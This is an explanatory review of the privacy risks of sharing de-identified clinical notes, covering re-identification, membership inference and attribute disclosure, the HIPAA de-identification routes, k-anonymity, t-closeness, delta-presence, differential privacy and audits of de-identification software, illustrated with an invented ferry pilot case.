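# Privacy risks in sharing clinical free text: re-identification, membership inference and attribute disclosure

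## Clinical notes, identifiers and the three privacy threats

Clinical free text is the part of a health record that doctors, nurses and other staff write in ordinary language, such as consultation notes, referral and discharge letters, nursing notes, and reports on scans and tissue samples. It is also called unstructured text, in contrast to the structured part of the record, where staff choose diagnoses, drugs and tests from fixed lists of codes. Hospitals and companies share free text with researchers, who use it to study disease, and with developers, who use it to train language models. Before sharing it, they usually remove names and other identifiers, which is called de-identification. This reduces the risk to patients, but someone may still work out whom a note describes (re-identification), find out that a given patient's note is in a collection or was used to train a model (membership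 inference), or learn a sensitive fact about a patient (attribute disclosure).

Researchers disagree about how large the risk is. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, judge the risk of re-identification "very low" when de-identified notes stay inside a secure computer system. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not enough*, attacked a model trained on de-identified notes and could tell, well above chance, which notes had been used to train it. They can both be right because the first paper considers whether a vetted researcher could identify the patient in a note, while the second considers whether someone could use a released model to learn about its training data.

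### What the notes hold and who wants them

A diagnosis code records that a patient has a condition, but seldom how sure the doctor was, which treatments had already failed, or who was at home to help. *Toward the Development of Data Governance Standards for Using Clinical Free-Text Data* (Jones, Ford and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from an invented clinic letter about a possible brain malformation. If software extracts the name of the malformation without the word "suggestive", it records a suspicion as a diagnosis. If it also drops a "no" further down, it reports a finding that the doctor had ruled out.

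In mental health, pathology and imaging, the codes hold very little, and much of the important information exists only as text. Ford and colleagues argue that research limited to codes therefore underserves patients in those specialties. They also point out that staff often assign codes for billing, so the text may reflect what happened more closely. At one mental health trust in south London, researchers have already built more than 100 language-processing applications on the records and published over 300 papers with them.

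Most of these researchers want to turn the text into variables they can count rather than read it themselves. Ford and colleagues separate two activities that expose patients to different degrees. People have to read a sample of notes and mark the relevant words to build an extraction program, but running the finished program on millions of further notes requires hardly any human reading. Other groups train models to predict death, readmission or length of stay from the text. There is also a commercial market. HealthVerity, a US health data company, has announced a de-identified dataset built from over 2.5 billion notes, for sale to drug companies among others.

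### One note, three threats

The following note is invented. A real one would run to several pages and would name the tumour.

> ___ is a 52-year-old ferry pilot from a small island, admitted on ___ for removal of a rare tumour. Past history: HIV, on treatment.

The hospital has removed the name and the dates. Suppose a data analyst who once crewed the same ferry as the pilot opens the file. He knows the pilot's age, job and island, and remembers his months off work for an operation. This is auxiliary information, the knowledge an attacker brings from elsewhere. When the analyst uses it to recognise his old colleague, he has re-identified him. In its guidance on de-identification, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists three requirements for any such link: details that single out one record, a source that holds names, and a way to match the two. The analyst knows the name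 from memory. A stranger would find re-identification harder, because he would need a newspaper story or a staff list and would still have to rule out a second pilot of the same age.

Membership inference starts with a known person and tries to determine whether a collection includes their records. Suppose an HIV clinic releases a corpus of its letters, or a model trained on them, and someone wants to know whether the ferry pilot's letters are included. In the attack that Sarkar and colleagues describe, the attacker has obtained a note about the target, removes the identifiers in the same way as the clinic did, and tests whether the model responds to the note as it would to text from its training data. A positive result means that the pilot was a patient of an HIV clinic, whatever the letters contain. The need for a note limits the attack, since someone who already has the pilot's full record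 has little left to learn. The attack reveals most when the note does not mention HIV, for example when it is a surgeon's letter about the tumour that the clinic filed with its own papers.

Suppose an employer knows that the pilot is in the hospital's dataset because he was a patient there in the years it covers. The employer searches for ferry pilots in their fifties and finds two notes. The employer can't tell which one is the pilot's, but both list HIV, so the employer learns the pilot's HIV status without identifying his record. This is attribute disclosure. It can happen even if the notes never mention HIV, because the drug list can reveal the diagnosis.

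One threat often leads to another. When the analyst recognises the pilot, he reads the rest of the note and learns about the HIV. Knowing that someone is in the HIV clinic's corpus amounts to knowing his diagnosis. Knowing that someone is in a dataset also makes his note easier to pick out, because the attacker can be more confident that a note about a ferry pilot is about the one he is looking for. But each threat can also occur alone. The pilot's wife might recognise his note and learn nothing new. Someone might establish that he is in a large general hospital's corpus and learn little more than that he was once a patient there. The employer with the two matching notes learned an attribute without re-identifying anyone.

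Research on health data commonly uses this division. *Anonymize or synthesize?* applies it to heart failure records and notes that anonymisation and synthetic data typically give explicit protection only against re-identification. A hospital that removes names from its notes has therefore addressed only one of the three threats.

### Direct identifiers, quasi-identifiers and what software removes

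A direct identifier, such as a full name or a record number, points to one person by itself. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022) defines a quasi-identifier, or indirect identifier, as publicly known information that is harmless in isolation but may identify someone when combined with other details in the same text. In the pilot's note, the quasi-identifiers are his age, his job, the island and the tumour. HHS cites estimates that the combination of year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the postal code is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, while the combination of full date of birth, sex and the five-digit code is unique for over half.

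Those figures come from tables, where every record has the same columns. In free text, nobody knows beforehand which details a doctor has recorded. Ford and colleagues give the example of a patient who lives on the fourteenth floor of a council block with a broken lift. Because the number and kind of such details vary between documents, they conclude that the risk from combining them cannot be calculated as it can for columns.

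In *Beyond De-Identification*, Baroud, Raithel and colleagues (2025) marked the indirect identifiers that remained in 100 de-identified discharge summaries. They used nine categories and considered acquaintances, relatives and hospital staff as possible attackers. They marked 6,199 passages, about 62 per summary. This total makes the risk look greater than it is, because 4,006 of the passages were expressions of time and 1,421 were mentions of wards or staff, most of which would help an outsider very little. Only 99 described the circumstances of an accident or incident, and 59 gave a person's job, insurance, legal status or criminal history. These rarer passages would be more useful to a neighbour or a newspaper reader, and "ferry pilot" is a detail of this kind. The team did not try to identify anyone, so the counts don't show how often such passages would lead to re-identification.

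*A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (Yogarajan, Mayo and Pfahringer, 2018) describes two stages of de-identification, finding the identifiers and then replacing them. Redaction replaces them with blanks or labels, while surrogate replacement uses realistic invented values. In the survey's example, John Smith of Waikato Hospital becomes Thomas Benjamin of South Regional Hospital, all the dates change, and his job changes from bartender to waiter. A real name that the software misses stands out among the blanks in a redacted note, but a reader cannot tell it from the invented names in a note with surrogates. Surrogates take more work, because the same patient has to keep the same false name through years of notes.

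Recall and precision measure how well the finding stage works. Recall is the share of true identifiers that the software marks, and precision is the share of marked passages that are identifiers. If a batch of notes contains 100 identifiers and the software marks 110 passages, 97 of them correctly, its recall is 97% and its precision is 97/110, or about 88%. When recall is low, names remain in the text, and when precision is low, medical content is lost. Raising recall can lower precision, as with the surname Green, which Jones and colleagues use as an example. Software that deletes the word everywhere will remove every mention of the name, but also the word "green" where it describes a patient's phlegm.

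Software with high recall can still leave identifying details in many notes, for two reasons. First, the chance of missing something grows with the number of identifiers in a note. If each note holds ten identifiers and the software misses each with a probability of 3%, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%, of the notes keep at least one, although a single leaked item, such as a common first name, will usually identify nobody. Second, evaluators compute recall against a list of things to be found. If occupation is not on the list, software with perfect recall leaves "ferry pilot" in the note.

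### What the law counts as de-identified

In the United States the list comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), whose privacy rule covers protected health information, meaning health information that can be tied to a person. The rule offers two routes out of its own reach. Under Safe Harbor a hospital removes 18 types of identifier, those of the patient and also those of relatives, employers and household members:

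- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postal code whose area holds more than 20,000 people
- dates other than the year, and exact ages over 89
- telephone numbers
- fax numbers
- email addresses
- social security numbers
- medical record numbers
- health plan numbers
- account numbers
- certificate and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers
- device identifiers
- web addresses
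- internet protocol addresses
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints
- full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining information could identify the patient. HHS applies these requirements to free text as well as coded fields. Its examples of actual knowledge resemble the ferry pilot's case: a record that gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, a researcher on the staff who would recognise a relative's series of operations, and a multiple birth that newspapers had covered. Having read studies of re-identification does not by itself give a hospital actual knowledge. The hospital must therefore remove the island's name but can keep the age of 52. It can also keep "ferry pilot" unless it notices that the description fits only one man.

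Under Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical or scientific experience examines the data and certifies that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify anyone from the data alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the method and the result. HHS requires no particular degree and sets no numerical threshold for the risk, reasoning that the risk from the same data can depend on who receives them. Some experts put an expiry date on the certificate because computers and outside data sources change. An expert could ask for the ferry pilot to be described as a "transport worker in his fifties", a change that the Safe Harbor list does not by itself require. Data de-identified by either method are no longer protected health information, and the hospital may share them without a contract, although HHS concedes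 that the remaining risk "is not zero".

European law defines the data it covers differently from HIPAA. Ford and colleagues equate de-identified data with what British and EU terminology calls pseudonymised data, in which the direct identifiers are gone but the sequence of events remains and may be unique to the patient. Such data are still personal data, so the law still governs their use. It exempts only anonymous data, from which a person is unlikely to be identified by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The pilot's note could therefore fall outside HIPAA under Safe Harbor and still be personal data in Europe. Whether a note is personal data may also depend on who holds it, because one holder may be unable to trace a note that another can easily trace.

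### Forms of release and who could attack them

A file on the open internet has the widest audience. Ford and colleagues mention MTSamples, a public collection of medical reports, but know of no de-identified British notes published this way. Anyone can read such a file in full, search it for an unusual occupation such as ferry pilot, and compare it with any other source. This remains possible for as long as copies exist, and the publisher cannot recall them.

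Most experiments on clinical text use notes that researchers download under an agreement, nearly always from MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which comes from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV-Note*, describe its current collection of text, which has 331,794 discharge summaries from 145,915 patients and 2,321,355 radiology reports. They removed identifiers to the Safe Harbor standard, replacing each with three underscores. The notes link to the coded data that Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, released for 364,627 patients. That release shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random number of days, which preserves the intervals between them. Someone who knew that the pilot went back into hospital nineteen days after his operation could look for that gap.

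To get the MIMIC files from PhysioNet, the platform that hosts them, a researcher must complete a course, prove their identity and sign the *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*. The signatory promises not to try to identify anyone, not to share access, and to report any identifying detail they find. The possible attackers are therefore credentialed users and anyone who obtains their copies. They can read complete notes on their own machines and combine them with any other data they choose, restrained by the signed promise and the threat of losing access.

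A secure data environment is a controlled computer system in which approved researchers analyse data without taking them away. Ford and colleagues compare it to a reference library; by that analogy, MIMIC would be a lending library. The operator vets people and projects, checks results before they leave, and can log what researchers do and forbid them to bring in other datasets. These controls stop researchers from matching thousands of records against a list of names. They do little about the analyst who used to crew the ferry, because no system can inspect what he remembers. Outsiders would have to break in or persuade an insider to help.

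Some custodians withhold the text and share only what software has extracted from it. The latest release from the All of Us Research Program, a large US health study, includes data from clinical notes for the first time, covering more than 99,000 participants according to the programme's *Curated Data Repository (CDR) version 9 Release Notes*. Researchers receive only coded medical conditions drawn from the notes, a limit that the programme's *Clinical Notes Data QC Report* attributes to its privacy methodology. Such a release would omit the ferry and the island but still include the HIV and the rare tumour.

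A hospital that shares a trained model releases no notes, but anyone who can use the model is a possible attacker. Such an attacker sees only the model's outputs, which are either a predicted diagnosis with its probability or generated text. These outputs can still reveal information about the training data, because models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, and because language models sometimes reproduce passages from that data, which researchers call memorisation. An attacker who can download the model can also examine its internal values. For this reason, the custodians of MIMIC ask anyone who trains a model on it to treat the model as sensitive and share it only under the same agreement as the notes.

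Finally, synthetic notes are notes that a model has written to resemble real ones. They may go to anyone, since the aim is usually to share them more freely, and recipients see complete documents that are not supposed to describe any real person. How far that is true depends on how the notes were made. A developer can prompt a general language model without showing it any patient's record, or train a model on a hospital's past notes and have it generate new ones. Sarkar and colleagues extracted key phrases from each real note and had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, write a new note around them. If the phrases from the pilot's note included his job, his tumour and his HIV, the new note would describe him in different words. Sarkar and colleagues found that when their synthetic notes were nearly as useful for training as real ones, they raised similar privacy concerns.

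## Theory: how each threat is defined and measured

### Counting the people who fit

To name the patient behind a note, an attacker has to rule out everyone else whom the note could describe. Suppose the ferry pilot from the invented note lives in a region of 1,000,000 people. Half of them are men, their ages spread evenly over 80 years, and one person in 5,000 pilots a ferry. The expected number of 52-year-old men who pilot ferries is then

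1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/5,000 = 1.25.

A number this small is worrying, but it is not enough to identify him. If on average 1.25 other people fit the description, the chance that nobody else does is e^−1.25, or about 29%. An attacker who stops at the first ferry pilot of the right age will therefore often name the wrong man.

The multiplication also wrongly treats sex, age and occupation as independent. At one person in 5,000, the region has 200 ferry pilots. If all of them are men between 25 and 64, about five are 52, four times the 1.25 that the formula gives. The formula also gives 1.25 for a woman of 75, but the region probably has no such ferry pilot, and if it has one, she is unique.

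Counting real people avoids this error. Sweeney (2002), in *k-anonymity*, reports from 1990 US census data that date of birth, sex and five-digit postal code probably made 87% of the population unique. She also bought the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. Six people on it shared the state governor's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postal code. That was enough to find the governor's entry in a file of state employees' medical data without names.

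Sweeney's remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a table to occur in at least k rows. A hospital can achieve this by making values coarser, such as replacing "52" with "fifties" and the island with its province, and by deleting rows whose combination is still too rare. Someone who knows only the pilot's quasi-identifiers then has at most a 1/k chance of picking his row.

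That figure assumes a single guess. *Evaluating the risk of patient re-identification from adverse drug event reports* (El Emam, Dankar and colleagues, 2013) models two kinds of attacker. A mildly motivated attacker checks one candidate and gives up, while a highly motivated attacker checks every candidate until stopped by money or practical obstacles. With five candidates, a single check has a one in five chance of success, and checking all five always succeeds if the attacker can recognise the correct match.

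The attacker may also face more candidates than the table holds. Simon, Shortreed and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing and Minimizing Re-identification Risk in Research Data*, give the example of an insurer that covers one in five residents of a state. If three of its patients share a set of details, about 15 people in the state probably do, so a link to a statewide register of car crashes has about a one in 15 chance of being right. If the attacker knows that the target is insured there, the chance rises to one in three. *Assessing the risk of re-identification arising from an attack on anonymised data* (2022) cautiously assumes that the attacker knows the patient is in the data and knows every quasi-identifier of every admission.

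### Why a note has no k

Sweeney defined k-anonymity for tables and assumed that the data holder can tell which columns an outsider might also have. A clinical note has no column for occupation, so whether and how a job is recorded depends on the doctor. The pilot's doctor wrote down his job, but another ferry pilot's doctor may have left it out or written "works on the boats". A search for "ferry pilot" would then find one note, and k would appear to be 1 although the collection holds notes on two ferry pilots.

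Treating every detail as a column does not help, because the number of combinations grows too fast. Simon and colleagues point out that 20 yes-or-no fields already define over a million combinations, so even among millions of records, many combinations occur only once. A discharge summary contains far more than 20 facts, so nearly every summary would be unique, and k would be 1 for both the ferry pilot and a patient with ordinary appendicitis.

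Uniqueness of this kind does not necessarily expose anyone. Simon and colleagues point out that the exact amounts of someone's last five bank transactions may be unique but identify that person only to someone who already has the bank's records. For a table, the custodian can check which columns also appear in a voter list or death register. For notes, the custodian would have to check every phrase, and no register lists what a neighbour or former colleague remembers. This is the practical reason behind Ford and colleagues' view that nobody can calculate the risk from combined details in text.

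One way to estimate re-identification risk in free text is to turn part of the text into a table. *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report* describes this for a drug company's report on a trial. An anonymisation company extracted dates, demographic details, medical history and serious adverse events, estimated k-anonymity from them, and combined the result with the recall of its software. European and Canadian regulators recommend a limit of 0.09 on the resulting risk, or about one in eleven. Such an estimate covers only the types of detail chosen for extraction.

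### The risk product

Another way to get a probability is to start from the identifiers the software misses. Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues (2016), in *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification*, assume that any missed direct identifier will reveal the patient. The share of identifiers missed can then understate the share of patients exposed. In their example, 100 notes contain 250 surnames and the software finds 230, a recall of 92%. If the 20 it misses are in 20 different notes, it has exposed 20% of the patients, although it missed only 8% of the surnames. The gap can be much larger in practice. On a public test set, one tool found 80% of the direct identifiers but removed all of them from only 19% of the notes.

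They therefore calculate the risk for a whole note. For direct identifiers it is

1 − ∏ (1 − h × wᵢ × (1 − rᵢ)),

where the product runs over types of identifier such as surnames and record numbers. Here wᵢ is the share of notes that contain type i, and rᵢ is the share of those notes from which the software removes every instance of it. The factor h is the chance that a reader can tell a missed identifier from the surrogates around it, which they set at 0.1 on the basis of earlier experiments. They apply this discount only when recall is high, because a note full of missed identifiers would be easier to see through. For quasi-identifiers they require at least two to leak from the same note. Finally, unless the notes are going to the public, they multiply by the chance that the recipient will attempt re-identification at all.

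In a test on 120 notes from the University of Michigan, the software missed 2.4% of direct identifiers and 12.4% of quasi-identifiers. From these rates, the model calculated average risks of 0.74% and 0.22%, respectively. Quasi-identifiers have the lower risk, despite leaking about five times as often, because the model counts them only when two leak together and then applies discounts. Four of the paper's eight authors had a financial interest in a company that develops de-identification software.

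Ford and colleagues adapt this model to notes with surrogates in a secure data environment. They multiply three probabilities:

chance of a leak × chance that the attacker recognises it × chance that the attacker gains access.

They put the first at 1% to 3%, because the best software finds 97% to 99% of identifiers. They put the second close to zero, citing two studies in which readers, even clinicians looking at their own notes, could hardly ever pick out the real identifiers. They put the third near zero because the operator vets people and projects.

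The near-zero result reflects the security of the environment more than the content of the notes. With a 3% chance of a leak, a 10% chance of recognition and, for illustration, a 1% chance of access, the product is 0.003% per identifier. An approved researcher already has access, so for that person the chance of access is 100% and the product is 0.3%, a hundred times higher for the same notes. If a note has ten identifiers, the chance that such a reader recognises at least one real one is about 3%. This figure overstates the danger because, as Ford and colleagues observe, a leaked "James" identifies nobody in Britain.

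The product also has no term for quasi-identifiers that the software was never meant to remove. If recall is perfect, the product is zero even though "ferry pilot" is still in the note. Ford and colleagues discuss such details as a separate route to re-identification but leave them out of the formula. Scaiano and colleagues do include quasi-identifiers, but only the types their software looked for, such as dates, ages, places and organisations, and not occupation. They also acknowledge that a single quasi-identifier may be enough to re-identify a patient with a very rare disease. *No Intruder, no Validity* (2021) makes the broader objection that recall and precision are not sufficient to assess a system for anonymising text. The product is a reasonable estimate of the risk that an outsider gains access and exploits a missed name, but it cannot show that the overall risk of re-identification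 is "very low".

### Attribute disclosure: from k-anonymity to t-closeness

A k-anonymous table can still reveal a diagnosis. The employer learned the pilot's HIV status from two notes that both listed HIV, and he could learn it the same way from a group of any size k if everyone in it had HIV.

*ℓ-Diversity* (Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues) calls this the homogeneity attack and estimates how often it could succeed. Its example has 60,000 records in groups of five, with three equally common diagnoses unrelated to the quasi-identifiers. The chance that all five members of a group share a diagnosis is 3 × (1/3)⁵, or 1 in 81. About 148 of the 12,000 groups would therefore have only one diagnosis, exposing the diagnoses of about 740 people. The number could be higher in real data, where diagnoses cluster by age and place.

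Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, ℓ different values are enough. Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian (2007), in *t-Closeness*, show that this can provide little protection. Suppose 1% of the people in a table have a virus. A group of 49 positive patients and one negative patient is 2-diverse, but anyone who knows that a person is in that group can infer a 98% chance that they are infected. Measuring diversity by entropy, which reflects how evenly the values are spread, does not solve the problem, because 49 positives and one negative have the same entropy as one positive and 49 negatives. Different values can also have similar meanings. A group whose diagnoses are gastric ulcer, gastritis and stomach cancer is 3-diverse, but anyone who can place a person in it learns that they have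 a stomach disease.

Li and colleagues propose t-closeness, which requires the distribution of the sensitive attribute in each group to differ from its distribution in the whole table by at most t. For a yes-or-no attribute, the distance is the difference between the two proportions. If 1% of the table has HIV and t is 0.1, no group may have more than 11%. For ordered values, such as salaries, the distance also depends on how far apart the values are, so a group whose salaries are all low is further from the whole table than one whose salaries are spread out.

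The employer begins with some belief about the pilot's HIV status. He revises it when he sees how common HIV is in the whole table, and again when he finds the pilot's group. Li and colleagues' rule limits only the second revision, because the purpose of publishing the data is to inform people about the population.

This still counts some ordinary research findings as disclosures. Suppose a study of hospital notes found that a lung disease was common among ferry pilots because of engine fumes. The employer could then raise his estimate for every ferry pilot, including one who had never been to the hospital. A strict t-closeness rule would suppress the finding, and Li and colleagues accept that their method loses useful information of this kind. A better test of what the pilot's record reveals about him compares what the employer could infer from the release with and without that record. Anything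 the employer could infer in both cases comes from statistics about people like the pilot.

Few measurements compare a classifier's accuracy on patients in a release with its accuracy on patients outside it. *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on anonymised or synthetic text and describes a common approach to attribute inference. Researchers train one classifier on the original text and another on the anonymised text, and count a fall in accuracy as a gain in privacy. If a classifier predicts a diagnosis correctly for 80% of patients in a release, researchers also need its accuracy on patients outside the release to tell how much of the 80% comes from the patients' own records.

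It is also unclear which facts in free text are sensitive. ℓ-diversity and t-closeness require the publisher to sort columns into quasi-identifiers and sensitive attributes. The pilot's tumour belongs in both categories, because he keeps it secret from his employer and a colleague who remembers his operation could use it to identify him.

### Presence in a dataset

An attacker can learn whether the pilot is in a dataset without finding his row, and k-anonymity may not prevent this. *Hiding the Presence of Individuals from Shared Databases* (Nergiz, Atzori and Clifton, 2007) gives an example with a public list of nine people, five of whom are in a research dataset. The publisher reduces the five rows to "over 40" and little else, so they look alike and the table is 5-anonymous. But exactly five people on the public list are over 40, so all of them must be in the dataset.

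Their alternative, δ-presence, requires that for every person on the public list, the probability of being in the private dataset, given the released data, lie between a lower limit δmin and an upper limit δmax. In the example, coarsening the rows differently gives everyone on the list a probability of one half or two thirds.

They derive the limits from the harm that disclosure could do. They put the annual cost of diabetes, which about 7% of Americans had, at around $10,000 per person. They assume that an employer would ignore a $100 difference in a job applicant's expected cost. A release may then raise the employer's belief that an applicant has diabetes by at most $100/$10,000, or one percentage point. For a dataset covering 4% of the public list, this gives an upper limit of about 5% on the probability of membership. They also set a lower limit, because an employer could favour applicants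 who were almost certainly not in the diabetes data.

In *δ-Presence*, Nergiz, Atzori and Clifton (2025) say the method's main weakness is that the publisher has to model the attacker's knowledge accurately. If the attacker also knows that diabetes is more common in older people, he can raise his estimate for the oldest person in a group above the intended two thirds. The method is also harder to apply to free text, because the calculation needs columns that the notes and the public list have in common.

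### The membership game for models

Researchers usually define membership inference as a game. A developer randomly splits a collection of records into a training set and a held-out set, then trains a model on the training set. A coin toss decides which set the attacker is given a record from, and the attacker must say which set it was. The split has to be random because if the held-out records came from later years, the attacker could win by reading the dates. *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for synthetic data in which the tester sets aside 5% of the training data beforehand and later mixes it with an equal number of training records.

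Most membership inference attacks score each record, for example by the model's confidence, and call it a member if the score passes a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack calls members, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it calls members. The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When half the candidates are members, accuracy is 1/2 plus half the advantage, so an accuracy of 60% means an advantage of 0.2.

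Raising the threshold lowers both the true and false positive rates. The AUC summarises performance across all thresholds and equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. It is a poor measure of the risk to the worst-affected patients. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and can only guess about everyone else. Its AUC is 0.01 + 0.99/2 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing, but with 100,000 patients in the training data it exposes 1,000 of them. Researchers therefore also report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 1%. This attack would have a true positive rate of at least 1% even with no false positives.

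Steier and colleagues, who work for the synthetic-data company Gretel, describe a grading scheme that runs many attacks, grades a dataset "Excellent" when precision and accuracy are below 0.5, and averages the results into one overall grade. Because the overall grade is an average, a dataset could score well and still be dangerous for a few patients with unusual records.

None of these measures gives the chance that a positive result is right, because that also depends on how many of the candidates are members. Take an attack with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%, and 10,000 candidates:

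| Members among the candidates | Members called members | Non-members called members | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 2,500 | 150 | 94% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 500 | 270 | 65% |
| 100 (1%) | 50 | 297 | 14% |

Experiments usually resemble the first row. An attacker who tests everyone in a town against the HIV clinic's model is closer to the last row, and six out of seven of the attacker's accusations would be false. A positive result still raises the probability of membership from 1% to 14%, and a false accusation of HIV can also do harm. If the attack kept its 50% true positive rate but had a false positive rate of only 0.1%, 83% of positive results would be correct even when 1% of candidates are members.

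The starting probability depends on the attacker. A neighbour who has seen the pilot enter the clinic starts well above 1%, so a positive result from the same attack may be conclusive for him.

### Differential privacy and its bound

Differential privacy puts a limit on every possible attack. It applies to a procedure that includes some randomness, such as training a model with added noise. In the definition that Steier and colleagues give, take any two datasets d and d′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible results. The procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

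Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε is small, the result is almost as likely with the pilot's record as without it. The δ here is a small allowance for failure, unrelated to the δ in δ-presence, and is zero in the derivation below.

Suppose the attacker calls the pilot a member whenever the trained model falls in the set S. If the developer trained on the pilot's record, this happens with a probability equal to the true positive rate, TPR. If not, it happens with a probability equal to the false positive rate, FPR. The definition therefore gives

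TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR.

It also holds for the results outside S, with the two datasets exchanged:

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR).

Write A for the advantage, TPR − FPR. Subtracting FPR from both sides of the first line, and 1 − TPR from both sides of the second, gives

A ≤ (e^ε − 1) × FPR and A ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − TPR).

Since FPR + (1 − TPR) = 1 − A, adding the two gives 2A ≤ (e^ε − 1)(1 − A), and therefore

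A ≤ (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

The advantage cannot exceed 0.05 at ε = 0.1 or 0.46 at ε = 1. At ε = 8 the limit is 0.999, which rules out almost nothing. A weak bound leaves open the possibility of an attack with such an advantage but does not show that one exists. Only experiments can show how successful known attacks are.

The first inequality is often more informative than the limit on the advantage. At ε = 1, an attack with a false positive rate of 0.1% can have a true positive rate of at most 0.27%. An attacker who initially believes there is a 1% chance that the pilot is a member can raise that estimate to at most 2.7%. The attack in the table, with a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 3%, is possible only if ε is at least 2.8.

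Differential privacy also compares a release that includes the pilot's record with one that leaves it out, which t-closeness does not do. This limits what anyone can learn about him because of his record, but researchers can still report that ferry pilots get lung disease. Differential privacy cannot apply to notes from which a hospital has only removed the names, because anyone who has the pilot's original letter can search the released file for the redacted copy. Ren and colleagues remark that most redaction methods would trivially fail a membership test for this reason.

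The guarantee covers whatever counts as one record. If a record is a note, the two datasets in the definition differ by a single note, but the pilot may have ten. Removing all ten takes ten steps, each of which can change the probabilities by a factor of e^ε, so the guarantee for him weakens from ε to 10ε. With ε = 1 per note, the limit on the advantage against him is 0.9999. His HIV status probably appears in several of the ten notes, so hiding whether any one of them was included does little to protect him. The record has to be everything the hospital holds on one patient, which Ren and colleagues give as their example of a well-defined record. Even then, the guarantee does not cover what a doctor wrote about him in his wife's notes.

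The same applies to the membership game. If the developer splits the collection by note, some of the pilot's notes may be used for training and others held out. An attacker who recognises the pilot in a held-out note is then scored as wrong, even though the model was trained on his other notes. Splitting by patient avoids this.

### What the formulas assume about attackers

Except for the differential privacy bound, all of these measures require information about the attacker that is not in the data. To calculate k, the custodian must know which details the attacker has, and δ-presence requires a model of what else the attacker knows. Scaiano and colleagues also include the probability that the attacker will attempt an attack, which they estimate from checklists covering the recipient's security, contracts, motives and resources. Because these estimates are subjective, they enter lowest,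 most likely and highest values and carry the uncertainty through to the result. This shows how much the result depends on the estimates, but the estimates are still no better informed.

Differential privacy avoids the need to estimate what an attacker knows by allowing for one who knows every other record in the dataset. Because its bound holds for any attacker, it cannot be used to judge whether someone with that knowledge exists or would attempt an attack.

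Personal knowledge is the hardest thing to estimate. Simon and colleagues note that a press report or an acquaintance may supply details that no custodian could anticipate. They can say only that the risk is higher for rare diagnoses and for conspicuous events such as hospital admissions, and the ferry pilot has both. His risk of re-identification depends largely on whether someone who knew him on the ferry ever reads the file, and nothing in the note determines whether that happens.

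## Audits: what de-identification leaves in the notes

An audit of de-identification compares software with human readers. The readers mark every identifier from an agreed list in a sample of notes to create a "gold standard". The software then processes the same notes without the marks, and the auditors count the identifiers it missed. These tests produce recall figures, including the 97% to 99% on which Ford and colleagues based their estimate of a "very low" risk.

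### Marking the notes and counting the misses

Teams build the gold standard in different ways. For *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, drew 4,500 notes at random from over 70 million. One person marked each note, and a second corrected the marks. For *SHIELD*, Posada, Datta and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark some 1,400 Stanford notes. Two people then reviewed each note, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Marking by machine first saves a lot of time, but reviewers may overlook what the machine missed. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that machine-first marking gave less reliable results on Australian pathology reports than having one person check another's work.

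Auditors also have to decide what counts as a miss. Suppose a note mentions "Margaret Hollis" and the software removes only "Margaret". Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, counts the name as found, because any overlap is enough. Posada and colleagues count it as missed, because they require the software to cover at least 80% of an identifier's characters. The difference can be large. In Burkin's test on discharge summaries, the rule-based tool Philter touched 99.4% of the identifiers but covered only 83.3% of their characters.

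### The i2b2 shared tasks

For years, most researchers tested their de-identification software on the same few collections of notes. The American research programme i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside) organised the first shared task in 2006, in which seven groups ran their software on the same notes. These were 889 discharge summaries from Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital group, according to *Semantic Modeling for Exposomics with Exploratory Evaluation in Clinical Context*. *Improved de-identification of physician notes through integrative modeling* later reported that a new method reached 98% recall and 62% precision on 220 of these summaries. The method would have ranked first in recall and last in precision among the original seven groups.

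The 2014 task covered more of the HIPAA list. Its 1,304 notes, from 296 patients, also came from Partners (*A study of deep learning methods for de-identification of clinical notes*). The organisers released 790 notes for training and kept 514 for testing (*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*). Many of today's models were trained on this collection.

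These collections have since become harder to access. The organisers of a further task in 2016 withdrew its notes over privacy concerns, according to *An Extensible Evaluation Framework Applied to Clinical Text Deidentification*. In 2026, Burkin found the i2b2 collections closed to new users.

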